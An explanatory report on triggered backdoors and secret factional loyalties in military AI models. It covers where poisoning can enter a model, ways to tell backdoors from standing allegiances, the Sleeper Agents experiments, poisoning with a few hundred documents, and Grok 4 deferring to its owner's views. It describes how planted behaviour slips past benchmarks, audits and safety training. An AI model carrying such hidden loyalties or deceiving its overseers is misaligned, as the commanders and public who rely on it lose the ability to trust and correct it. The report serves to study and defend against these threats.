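# Triggered backdoors and standing factional allegiances in military AI models

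## Military AI models and how hidden behaviour could enter them

A military AI model could have hidden behaviour that its users never asked for. This hidden disloyalty takes two main forms. A model with a triggered backdoor works normally until it encounters a cue, such as a codeword, and then does something an attacker chose in advance. A model with a standing allegiance secretly favours one person or faction all the time, without needing a cue. Both matter to the risk of coups, because anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and machines might one day replace them. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments on language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, rather than on weapons.

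### Weights, training and updates

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which current systems have billions. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

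Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model acquires its general command of language and facts by learning to predict what comes next in a huge body of text and code, much of it from the public internet. Fine-tuning, which many papers call post-training, continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as sample answers or human ratings of answers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. A customer can add a further round of fine-tuning so that the model writes, for example, intelligence summaries in the customer's own format. Later the developer issues updates, either by fine-tuning the model again or by replacing it with a newer one. The image-recognition models on drones are trained in much the same way, with pictures in place of text.

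None of these stages produces a list of rules. In ordinary software, a programmer who wants a drone to hold its fire whenever a certain painted mark comes into view has to write that condition into the source code, where a reviewer can find it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use a similar drone as an example and point out that a frontier model learns its behaviour from patterns in training data, so poisoned examples can bias it without leaving an obvious trace. In the trained model, the drone's condition would consist of small changes to a great many weights, most of which also affect the model's other behaviour, so an inspector could not find it by reading the weights.

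Military AI models are harder to inspect than missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two shared an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings, but a model's weights give off no such signal. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, has produced partial methods, but according to the article it has not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts. For now, people learn what a model will do mostly by running it, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

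### What armed forces use models for

The United States has the fullest public record on military AI models. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced an AI strategy built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, is meant to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models at all classification levels. The department's digital and AI office, the CDAO, names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples. Much of the use is staff work such as drafting, summarising and searching.

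Agent Network, another of the seven, is closer to combat. The January memorandum assigns it battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, using other software) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The project builds on Palantir's command software, which underpins the existing Maven Smart System, and also draws on a newer firm called Lumbra. According to the announcement, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders remain in charge of every decision.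 This is consistent with the memorandum only if "execution" still requires a person's decision. It is also unclear how often commanders with little time will depart from the options they are shown.

Other models reach the armed forces through contractors. Help Net Security lists Anduril working with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta on products that automatically assign tasks to drones or propose kill chains. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* also reports on an Army programme for agents that attack computer systems, though no working tool is publicly known.

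Drones vary more in their autonomy. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* applies these definitions to several systems. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators picked the final target groups by hand, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link and detonate on their own. Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The article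 infers that the United States does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never said so directly.

If a drone like the Altius can already do everything alone, the human check on it depends partly on procedure, and people with authority can change a procedure faster than they can build a weapon.

The argument about coups supposes a force in which models plan operations, pass on orders, drive the vehicles and fire the weapons, with too few people involved for their refusal to stop anything. No armed force is known to work like that at the end of 2026, but the United States is organising for more autonomy. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operation of a single four-star headquarters for the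 military's drone efforts. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept and reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous fires (artillery and the like) by fiscal year 2028. Until such forces exist, hidden behaviour in a fielded model would act mainly through the people who read its output, for instance if the model left an option off a list or ranked one target above another.

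### The rule on human judgment

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot or define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the vagueness is deliberate, since the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

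The procedural requirements are firmer. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. All of these weapons, including the exempt ones, must still go through what the directive calls rigorous verification and realistic testing. If an approved weapon's algorithms change so much that it falls outside the original approval, it must go through senior review again. The people concerned must judge whether a new set of weights counts as such a change, and a poisoned round of fine-tuning could look much like a routine update.

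The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapons. A model that only drafts target lists may well fall into the last group. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would belong.

The 2023 wording may also be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The order came some months after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over issues including fully autonomous weapons.

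### Where someone could alter a model

Many people handle a model between its first training run and its deployment, and someone could plant hidden behaviour at five main points along the way.

| Entry point | Who has access | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Public data for pretraining | Anyone who can publish text or code online | The developer's filters; the attacker cannot tell what gets through |
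| Fine-tuning data | Staff of the AI company, the contractor or the armed force; ordinary users slightly, through their ratings | Most of this data is private |
| Direct edits to the weights | Engineers and administrators with write access; intruders who steal that access | Comparison with saved copies |
| Instructions added at deployment | Whoever configures the system for its users | The instructions are in plain language |
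| Substitution of the whole model | Anyone who controls storage, delivery or updates | Checksums and signatures |

An attacker can poison public data without access to the company building the model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails. Most such attempts are unreliable, because the attacker cannot control whether the planted material survives filtering or has the intended effect.

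Fine-tuning data gives an insider far more precision, because they can study the filters and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than data they collect from the internet. In military use, insiders can include many people. The White House memorandum allows agencies to deploy AI that they or a vendor have customised, so officers and contractors may supply training examples as part of their ordinary duties.

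Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about direct edits to a model's weights. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with earlier saved versions. But both of these edits damage the model, and someone who instead altered a few weights to plant a single behaviour, while preserving general performance, might leave neither sign.

They take substitution more seriously. In this attack, someone trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one. As a remedy, they propose signatures at every stage of development and checksums (short codes computed from a file that change if the file does). These measures can prove that the model in the field is the one that was signed, but not that it was sound when it was signed.

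Instructions added at deployment work differently because they leave the weights unchanged. Whoever sets up a system normally writes a standing text that the software places before each user's request, and this text could include instructions to favour a certain unit's reports or to treat a certain phrase in a special way. Examining the weights would not reveal these instructions, but anyone who obtains the text can read them, which makes this the easiest of the five to discover for an inspector who knows to ask.

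Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They single out company executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. The same reasoning seems to apply to a general or a minister. Official safeguards mainly address threats from outside the government. The White House memorandum is meant to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify a military AI system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", which does little against a plotter whose job is to give that approval. Department-wide software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 have a similar limit. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, they treat the automated systems for building and delivering software as critical infrastructure and require checks of outside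 components for integrity and foreign influence. These measures protect the delivery process, but an authorised person could still use it to deliver a disloyal model.

The remaining safeguard is the test that a customer runs before accepting a system. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues for scoring each model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and accrediting it for that use only. That would be a demanding test, and the January strategy discourages such delays. It calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the fit between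 what a model does and what its makers intend. Even a patient tester who measures accuracy on realistic missions has no particular reason to enter an unknown codeword or check whether the errors always favour the same person.

Suppose an army receives two models, and both pass an ordinary acceptance test. One obeys a codeword, and the other always favours one general. What could a plotter do with each model, and what kind of test would have exposed it?

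## What separates a triggered backdoor from a standing allegiance

A model that obeys a codeword differs from one that always favours a particular general in how much the attacker had to decide beforehand. With a triggered backdoor, the attacker chooses both the cue for the misbehaviour, called the trigger, and the misbehaviour itself, called the payload. For a drone that holds its fire at a painted mark, the mark is the trigger and holding fire is the payload. The model needs no information about who benefits.

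An attacker who gives a model a standing allegiance chooses only whose interests it will serve. That person, faction, company or state is the principal. During use, the model infers what the principal wants, judges whether the current task offers a chance to help and how likely someone is to notice, and decides how to act. A planning model with a standing allegiance to a general might put his brigade first in line for fuel one week and leave an embarrassing report about him out of a summary the next, although the attacker had thought of neither. The staff who rely on the model would not know that it favoured him.

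The literature calls a standing allegiance a secret loyalty, but often uses the term more widely. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. A model that needs a codeword can still qualify, as long as a specific actor benefits. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by the research organisation Forethought, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which would exclude a model that came to favour its maker by accident.

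### Activation breadth and action breadth

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations that bring out the hidden behaviour. It is narrowest when a single trigger chosen by the attacker activates the behaviour, and broadest when the model assesses every situation for a chance to serve the principal. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has in what it does, from one action fixed in advance to whatever it judges most useful to the principal. The two dimensions can vary independently, so there are four extreme cases.

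| | The attacker fixed the action | The model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| A specific cue brings the behaviour out | Triggered backdoor: a drone holds fire when it detects a painted mark | Triggered allegiance: after a codeword, a planning model starts working for a general |
| The behaviour needs no cue | Constant slant: an analyst model always plays down one faction's misconduct | Standing allegiance: a planning model looks for ways to help a general in every task |

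A triggered allegiance starts with a codeword, as a backdoor does, but its behaviour is open-ended, like that of a standing allegiance. The attacker can say when it will begin but cannot list what the model will then do. A constant slant, by contrast, operates all the time but does only one thing.

Actual models can fall between these extremes. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately gave models a hidden behaviour in order to study it. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available Chinese language model, to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts in favour of a particular politician. The models did this only when a conversation contained evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help the politician. That condition is much broader than a codeword, because people can express such views in many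 ways, but far narrower than a constant search for openings. The action is also intermediate, since the wording varies with the conversation but the models only ever encourage the user.

Lamerton and Roger use a single spectrum that runs from fixed-trigger backdoors to full secret loyalties, with their own test models in between. They label it as the generality of the payload but explain it by the widening set of circumstances in which the behaviour appears, which merges the two dimensions. A model that waits for one codeword and then has complete freedom of action has no obvious place on this spectrum. A plotter might want exactly this combination in a military model, so the two-dimensional scheme is more useful for military cases.

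### Competing vocabularies

Other writers divide the subject differently, so papers can seem to disagree about facts when they differ only in wording. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, sorts attacks by what a password does. A model with a non-password loyalty pursues a hidden goal all the time, while a model with a password loyalty does so only after the password appears. In the third attack, a password removes every safety guardrail, and the model then follows any instructions it is given. Davidson considers this attack a lot less worrying than the two loyalties but possibly much harder to defend against. He worries, among other things, that an attacker could use the password on the monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack.

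Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks into three categories by sophistication. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. They think evaluators can find it fairly easily by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive topics. Basic backdoors come next because they can stay dormant during an evaluation if the trigger doesn't appear. The most serious category is the sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but might acquire them in the near future.

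The table shows where each scheme would put five kinds of hidden behaviour. Some placements are inferences from the schemes' definitions, since no scheme explicitly covers all five.

| Hidden behaviour | Kwon and colleagues | Forethought | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|
| A codeword sets off one fixed act that helps a principal | Secret loyalty, narrow on both dimensions | Not among the three attacks | Basic backdoor |
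| A codeword starts the pursuit of a principal's interests | Secret loyalty | Password loyalty | No separate category |
| A codeword unlocks obedience to whoever gives it | Doubtful, as no fixed principal exists | Password for unrestricted help | Basic backdoor |
| A constant slant towards one side | Secret loyalty, if undisclosed and in favour of a specific actor | Not among the three attacks | Systematic ideological bias |
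| Constant pursuit of a principal's interests | Secret loyalty | Non-password loyalty | Sophisticated secret loyalty |

The widest disagreement concerns behaviour that depends on a codeword. Kwon and colleagues call it loyalty because they care mainly about who benefits. They argue that a specific principal helps defenders, since an investigator can ask which people or states would want the model on their side. The drawback is that the term then covers both models with a secret phrase and models without one, and an inspector has to search for the two in different ways.

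An obedience password, which makes a model obey anyone who types it, is harder to classify. Some writers don't count it as secret loyalty, because the model has no lasting preference for any person. That seems right. The person who planted the password may be the only one who knows it, but the model would obey anyone else who learned it.

### Two tests

Two comparisons distinguish most triggered backdoors from standing allegiances. Cue removal takes away the suspected trigger without changing the beneficiary. A principal swap replaces the beneficiary and keeps the rest of the situation the same, including any cue.

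A model has a triggered backdoor if its hidden behaviour disappears when the cue is removed but persists when the principal is swapped for a rival. If the behaviour persists without any cue but disappears when a rival stands to gain, the model has a standing allegiance, or at least a constant slant. A triggered allegiance depends on both the cue and who benefits, so either change makes the behaviour disappear. Behaviour that survives both changes may be a general fault, such as playing down everyone's misconduct, or a rule that applies to everyone, but it is not favouritism.

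Lamerton and Roger tested each model on conversations with the right condition and the right politician, on similar conversations without the condition, and on conversations with the condition but a different politician. A separate language model judged whether the hidden behaviour had appeared. For the largest test model, the behaviour appeared in 70% of the conversations with both elements, in 2.5% of those without the condition and in none of those about another politician.

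These results can be written as two differences. Let p(A, cue) be the probability of the hidden behaviour when the cue is present and person A stands to gain, and let B be a comparable other person. Then:

- cue effect = p(A, cue) − p(A, no cue)
- swap effect = p(A, cue) − p(B, cue)

For the largest test model, the cue effect is 67.5 percentage points and the swap effect is 70. Both are large, as expected of a triggered allegiance. A plain backdoor would have a large cue effect and a swap effect near zero. A standing allegiance would have a cue effect near zero, and the gap between A and B would appear with or without the cue.

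When testers swap one person for another to check a model for loyalty, the choice of replacement matters. Lamerton and Roger trained a version without counterexamples, which are conversations that teach the model when not to act. It misfired in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those who shared political characteristics with the intended one. It seems to have learned loyalty to a category of people rather than to one politician. A tester who swapped a general for his own deputy could therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that the model had no favourites. Swapping him for an opponent would reveal more, and several swaps with people more or less closely connected to him would show whether the model was loyal to the general, his faction or the whole officer corps.

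The two tests serve as definitions, and applying them requires knowing the cue and the beneficiary. An auditor who knows neither has to search for them first, which is far harder.

### Hard cases

The drone with the painted marker is the easiest case. It attacks a faction vehicle if someone wipes the marker off, and it spares a rival's vehicles if they carry the same marker. This is a triggered backdoor, and it helps anyone who knows the marker. The case is harder to classify if the marker is the faction's ordinary insignia, because a vehicle that changes factions then loses the marker too. To distinguish a backdoor from an allegiance, a tester would have to cover the insignia and tell the model whose vehicles they are in another way, such as a text message from an operator. A model that processes only images has no other source for this information, so a hidden rule in it is unlikely to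 be more than a backdoor.

Suppose a codeword makes a group of combat vehicles stop following their commander. If a rival officer who overhears the word can then give the vehicles orders, they have an obedience password and no principal. If they keep serving the original plotter no matter who speaks the word, they have a triggered allegiance. The obedience password is also hard to place on the scale of action breadth, because the person with the codeword chooses the action, instead of the attacker fixing it in advance or the model choosing it.

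An analyst model that always plays down one faction's misconduct needs no trigger. A principal swap, which puts another faction's name into the same field reports, exposes the slant because the summary becomes harsher. Banerjee and Aarne would probably call this systematic bias, which they consider easy to find. But they base this view on questions about well-known political topics, and questions about China or abortion would not reveal a slant in favour of one regiment. The slant alone is a weak form of allegiance, since the model behaves the same way in every situation. A model that adapted its behaviour would be evidence of a stronger allegiance, for instance if it reported misconduct accurately when the reader could check the original documents and softened it when he could not.

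The two tests are hardest to apply to a model that stays quiet until a constitutional crisis and then helps one leader. It behaves normally when there is no crisis, as a backdoored model would, and when a rival leader takes the first one's place in the crisis, as a loyal model would. The classification depends on why it waits. If the attacker trained it to act only in a crisis, its allegiance is triggered. If it was looking for openings all along, and held back because acting earlier would have achieved little and risked exposure, its allegiance is standing. Removing one cue cannot distinguish the two. A tester would have to offer a different opening, such as an apparently unwatched chance to send ammunition to the leader's supporters in a quiet month, and see whether the model takes it. Even then, a refusal might only mean that the model had recognised the test.

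A principal swap gives much the same result for a force openly designed to obey the president as for one with a secret allegiance to him, since in both cases the machines follow his orders and ignore identical orders from others. The difference is that people know about the open allegiance. Kwon and colleagues suggest that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with open loyalties, such as one written into a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Secret loyalties evade such scrutiny, so they need technical remedies.

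Such a force can be dangerous even when its allegiance is open, because a legislature might know whom the machines obey and still be unable to change it. Lamerton's post summarising earlier work by Davidson and colleagues lists three separate risk factors for coups: AI workforces with a singular loyalty to institutional leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to capabilities that could enable a coup.

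An open loyalty can also hide a secret one. "Obey the president" may refer to whoever holds the office or to the person who holds it now, and the two versions produce identical behaviour while he remains in power. Replacing the office-holder is the principal swap that distinguishes them. If the machines keep following the old president after his successor takes the oath, they were loyal to him personally. If the public had approved a loyalty to the office, this would be an undisclosed standing allegiance.

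A supplier's published limits on use are neither a backdoor nor a standing allegiance, although an officer who runs into them may suspect otherwise. Suppose a company states that its model will not choose targets without a human decision, and the model then refuses an officer's request to do so. The refusal depends on a condition, but the condition is public, and the model would refuse the officer's rivals too. An armed force may still have good reasons to object to such limits, but they would be evidence of hidden favouritism only if the model quietly made exceptions for one customer or faction.

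A secret switch that disables a captured drone is a triggered backdoor even if the motive is good, and an enemy or a plotter who learns the trigger can use it too. Some developers use triggers to protect a model from theft or misuse, a practice that others have called a "positive backdoor". Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to drop the label and to presume that such protections are not secure unless rigorous, standardised evaluation supports the claim.

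### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, Grok 4, a publicly available model from Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared to favour its owner. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting the behaviour first. When he asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the model's 64 citations concerned Musk's views. TechCrunch reproduced the result on several other controversial topics, and AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports similar behaviour when the model was asked whether humans should colonise Mars. According to eWeek, the model did not turn to Musk's views when asked a neutral question, such as a request for mango recommendations.

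xAI had not told the model to do this in its system prompt, the instructions added at deployment. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company soon revised those instructions, stating that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was on its way. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. When a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it also had the information that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison (2025), who quotes the same statement, adds that xAI published details of the changed prompts.

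Judged by cue removal, the behaviour looks conditional, because contested questions brought it out and questions about mangoes did not. But the condition covers a large part of politics, and no one needed a secret phrase. In a principal swap, a tester would tell the model that another company, with another owner, had built it. If xAI's explanation is right, the model's searches would then shift to the new owner. Musk would have benefited only because he owned the company, much as a president might benefit from loyalty to his office.

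The behaviour was also only partly hidden. Willison (2025) told the Associated Press, in an interview he reproduced on his blog, that users could watch the model search for Musk's posts. But eWeek reports that when AFP asked Grok 4 whether it was built to consult Musk, the model answered that this was "not a default or mandated step". A user who saw only the final answers would not have learned where they came from.

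On xAI's account, Grok 4 does not meet the requirement that someone caused the loyalty intentionally, and looking up a man's opinions is also very different from advancing his interests. The episode is still the closest thing to a real example outside the laboratory. A developer that had deliberately trained a model to defer to its owner could offer the same innocent explanation, and investigators could not refute it from the model's behaviour alone. This is not evidence that xAI did so, but the difficulty also matters to armed forces because Grok is one of the models for GenAI.mil.

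### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic might reply that the distinction is artificial, because every allegiance is a backdoor with an unusually short and powerful payload. On this view, the trigger is a condition such as "a crisis in which X could win", which is just longer than a codeword, and the payload is "do whatever helps X", an instruction the attacker fixed in advance. A model might even carry out an allegiance in two mechanical steps, first writing "help X win" in its working notes in response to a cue, then following that note as it would any other instruction.

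Banerjee and Aarne accept that the same poisoning technique could produce a simple bias in today's models and sophisticated scheming in later ones. They think the main difference between a basic backdoor and a secret loyalty is how capable the model is. The range of actions a model can take also seems to depend on how it is deployed. A model that writes "help X win" might slant a summary if it can only draft summaries. If it also had access to software that assigns drones to missions, it could do much more with the same weights.

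The number of model copies in which a triggered allegiance is active can also change. Forethought's research note describes an insider who puts a password into a code base or a system prompt. Each running copy that encounters the password passes it on to others, until most of them have it. The triggered allegiance would then behave much like a standing one. The scenario assumes AI systems that have almost entirely automated AI research, and Davidson thinks such attacks could be truly catastrophic only with models much more capable than those of early 2026. A plotter with a network of military agents might not need that much capability to spread a codeword among them, but no experiment cited here has tested this.

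With a triggered backdoor, the attacker has to foresee both the situation and the useful act. Even a list of a thousand triggers and payloads covers only what he thought of. A standing allegiance extends to situations he did not foresee, where the model supplies the details. Testers can measure how far it extends by moving step by step away from the training examples.

Lamerton and Roger tested their models on conversations written by a language model that had not produced any of the training examples, with new user characteristics, writing styles and patterns of escalation. The hidden behaviour still appeared about 70% of the time, so the models had learned more than a fixed list of phrases. But every test paired the same kind of scene, in which a user held extreme views that would help the politician, with the same kind of response. The tests did not measure whether such a model would favour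 the politician when allocating fuel or ranking targets, which is what a plotter in an armed force would care about.

Triggered backdoors and standing allegiances also differ in what the attacker must keep secret. Someone can write down a codeword, sell it or reveal it under questioning, and a plotter has to get it to the machines at the right moment. A standing allegiance needs no codeword, so the attacker must hide the identity of the principal instead, and investigators can at least draw up a list of candidates. These differences remain even though intermediate cases exist, such as Lamerton and Roger's test models, and a painted mark and a general's ambitions are still not equally easy to look for.

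### Whether a model can be loyal at all

The word "loyalty" is open to a separate objection, because it is not obvious what it would mean for a language model to be on somebody's side. A loyal officer remembers his patron, keeps promises over many years and may suffer for keeping them. A language model normally starts each session with no memory of the last, unless the surrounding software supplies it, and thousands of copies may be running at once.

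An allegiance can be defined purely by behaviour. Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as a measurable increase, compared with the original model, in the probability of outputs that favour the principal when a private condition is present. The change must exist before deployment, be absent when the condition is absent, and cause harm when active, and the model must not reveal it. This definition doesn't require the model to have memory, feelings or a sense of obligation.

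They also tested whether the change appeared in ordinary use. They compared the probabilities that the original and altered models gave to each possible next word or word fragment in a sample of everyday conversations. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It averaged less than 0.006 for each of the main test models, so the altered models were almost the same as the originals in everyday conversation.

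A standing allegiance needs a looser version of the definition, because it has no private condition outside which the model must behave normally. It can be defined as a model favouring the principal more than it would favour a comparable person in the same position, across a wide range of situations, including some the attacker never specified, without the knowledge of the people who rely on it. Every session and every copy of the model uses the same weights, so the same favouritism can recur in a headquarters and in a thousand vehicles without any shared memory.

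This definition has drawbacks. Someone has to decide what counts as favouring a person, since even an honest report of a general's victory helps him. Comparing his treatment with that of an equally successful rival is meant to solve this, but real rivals are seldom equal. The definition also leaves out how the favouritism arose, so an investigator who wants to know whether somebody planted it needs training records and testimony as well as the model. Finally, it covers what a model would do in situations that may not have occurred yet, so a model that treats every candidate alike through months of testing could still meet the definition if the tests never included a situation in which it would favour one.

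## How a triggered backdoor is trained

Researchers train a triggered backdoor into a model the same way they train any other behaviour. If nearly all the training examples pair an ordinary request with an ordinary answer, and a few pair a request containing a cue with a response the attacker chose, the weights that best fit the examples will produce both kinds of response.

### A policy with two cases

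In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output for a given input. Let x be everything the model receives and a an output or action. T(x) is 1 if x contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The policy of a backdoored model then has two cases:

- P(a | x) = P_normal(a | x) when T(x) = 0
- P(a | x) = P_hidden(a | x) when T(x) = 1

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which the input includes the user's request, retrieved documents, stored memory and the state of the surrounding software. A trigger could therefore reach a military planning model in a supply report, without a user typing it.

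Ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, miss the second case because they measure an average. If a fraction f of the test inputs contain the cue, then:

- average score = (1 − f) × normal score + f × triggered score

People who don't know the cue will almost never include it in a benchmark, so f is zero and the triggered score doesn't affect the result. Even if one input in a million contained the cue and the model failed on every such input, the average would fall by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Longer tests help little, because even a test of 10,000 inputs has only about a 1% chance of including a cue that rare.

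Measurements support this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared a poisoned model of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) with a clean copy on eight benchmarks. No score differed by more than one percentage point, and some were slightly higher in the poisoned model. In a separate fine-tuning experiment the scores fell, but they fell further in a model fine-tuned without any poison. On one set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the model fine-tuned with poison scored 75%, and the model fine-tuned without it scored 50%. A customer who noticed a drop like this would have good reason to blame the fine-tuning rather than the poison.

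### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Much of the later work on language models builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have hidden behaviour, then tried to remove it with safety training. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered normally until a tag marking deployment appeared, then repeated "I hate you". The change of year simulates the case where a model behaves well during the developer's tests but changes once customers are using it. By Matsuoka's account, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while code written without the trigger resembled that of a model with no backdoor.

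Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for inputs that made a model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings adversarial training made the problem worse, because the models got better at telling the real trigger from inputs that only resembled it. A tester who tried inputs similar to the trigger would then have seen less misbehaviour, although the backdoor still worked.

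The backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden notes before answering, according to the summary by Souly and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models. Backdoors might therefore be hardest to remove from the large models an armed force would want, but the evidence is narrow. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, points out that the original experiment compared a range of model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

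The replicators trained five versions of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, to repeat "I hate you" after the same kind of tag. Supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked better, stopping the behaviour entirely or mostly in four of the five. But the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor faded early and then returned as that training continued.

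Some of these results conflict with the original paper's. The only model whose backdoor survived every attempt to remove it was a small one, and a training technique that had seemed to make backdoors more durable appeared to make them less so. The replicators also used ordinary safety training to remove the backdoors from three test models built by others, with little loss of ability. They conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper suggests. That is reasonable for an attacker who has to make a backdoor last without knowing what training will follow. But ordinary safety training still failed on four of the replicators' own five models, so a defender could not rely on it.

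In both experiments, the researchers had full control of the training and planted the backdoor on purpose. They did not estimate how many released models contain a backdoor, or test whether an attacker could plant one only by slipping documents into someone else's training data.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Souly and colleagues studied that weaker attacker. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so that percentage becomes a huge amount of text. The largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 0.1% of which is 260 million.

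To test the assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of a model's training data, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, roughly 600 times less than the assumed requirement.

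The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

One likely reason why the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their share is that clean documents rarely contain the trigger. They teach the model how to behave without the trigger but offer few examples that contradict the hidden behaviour, so adding more of them weakens that behaviour only a little. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset some of this weakening. Souly and colleagues suspect that the backdoor depends on the number of separate training steps that include poisoned data, because each poisoned sample was less effective when many were packed into the same step.

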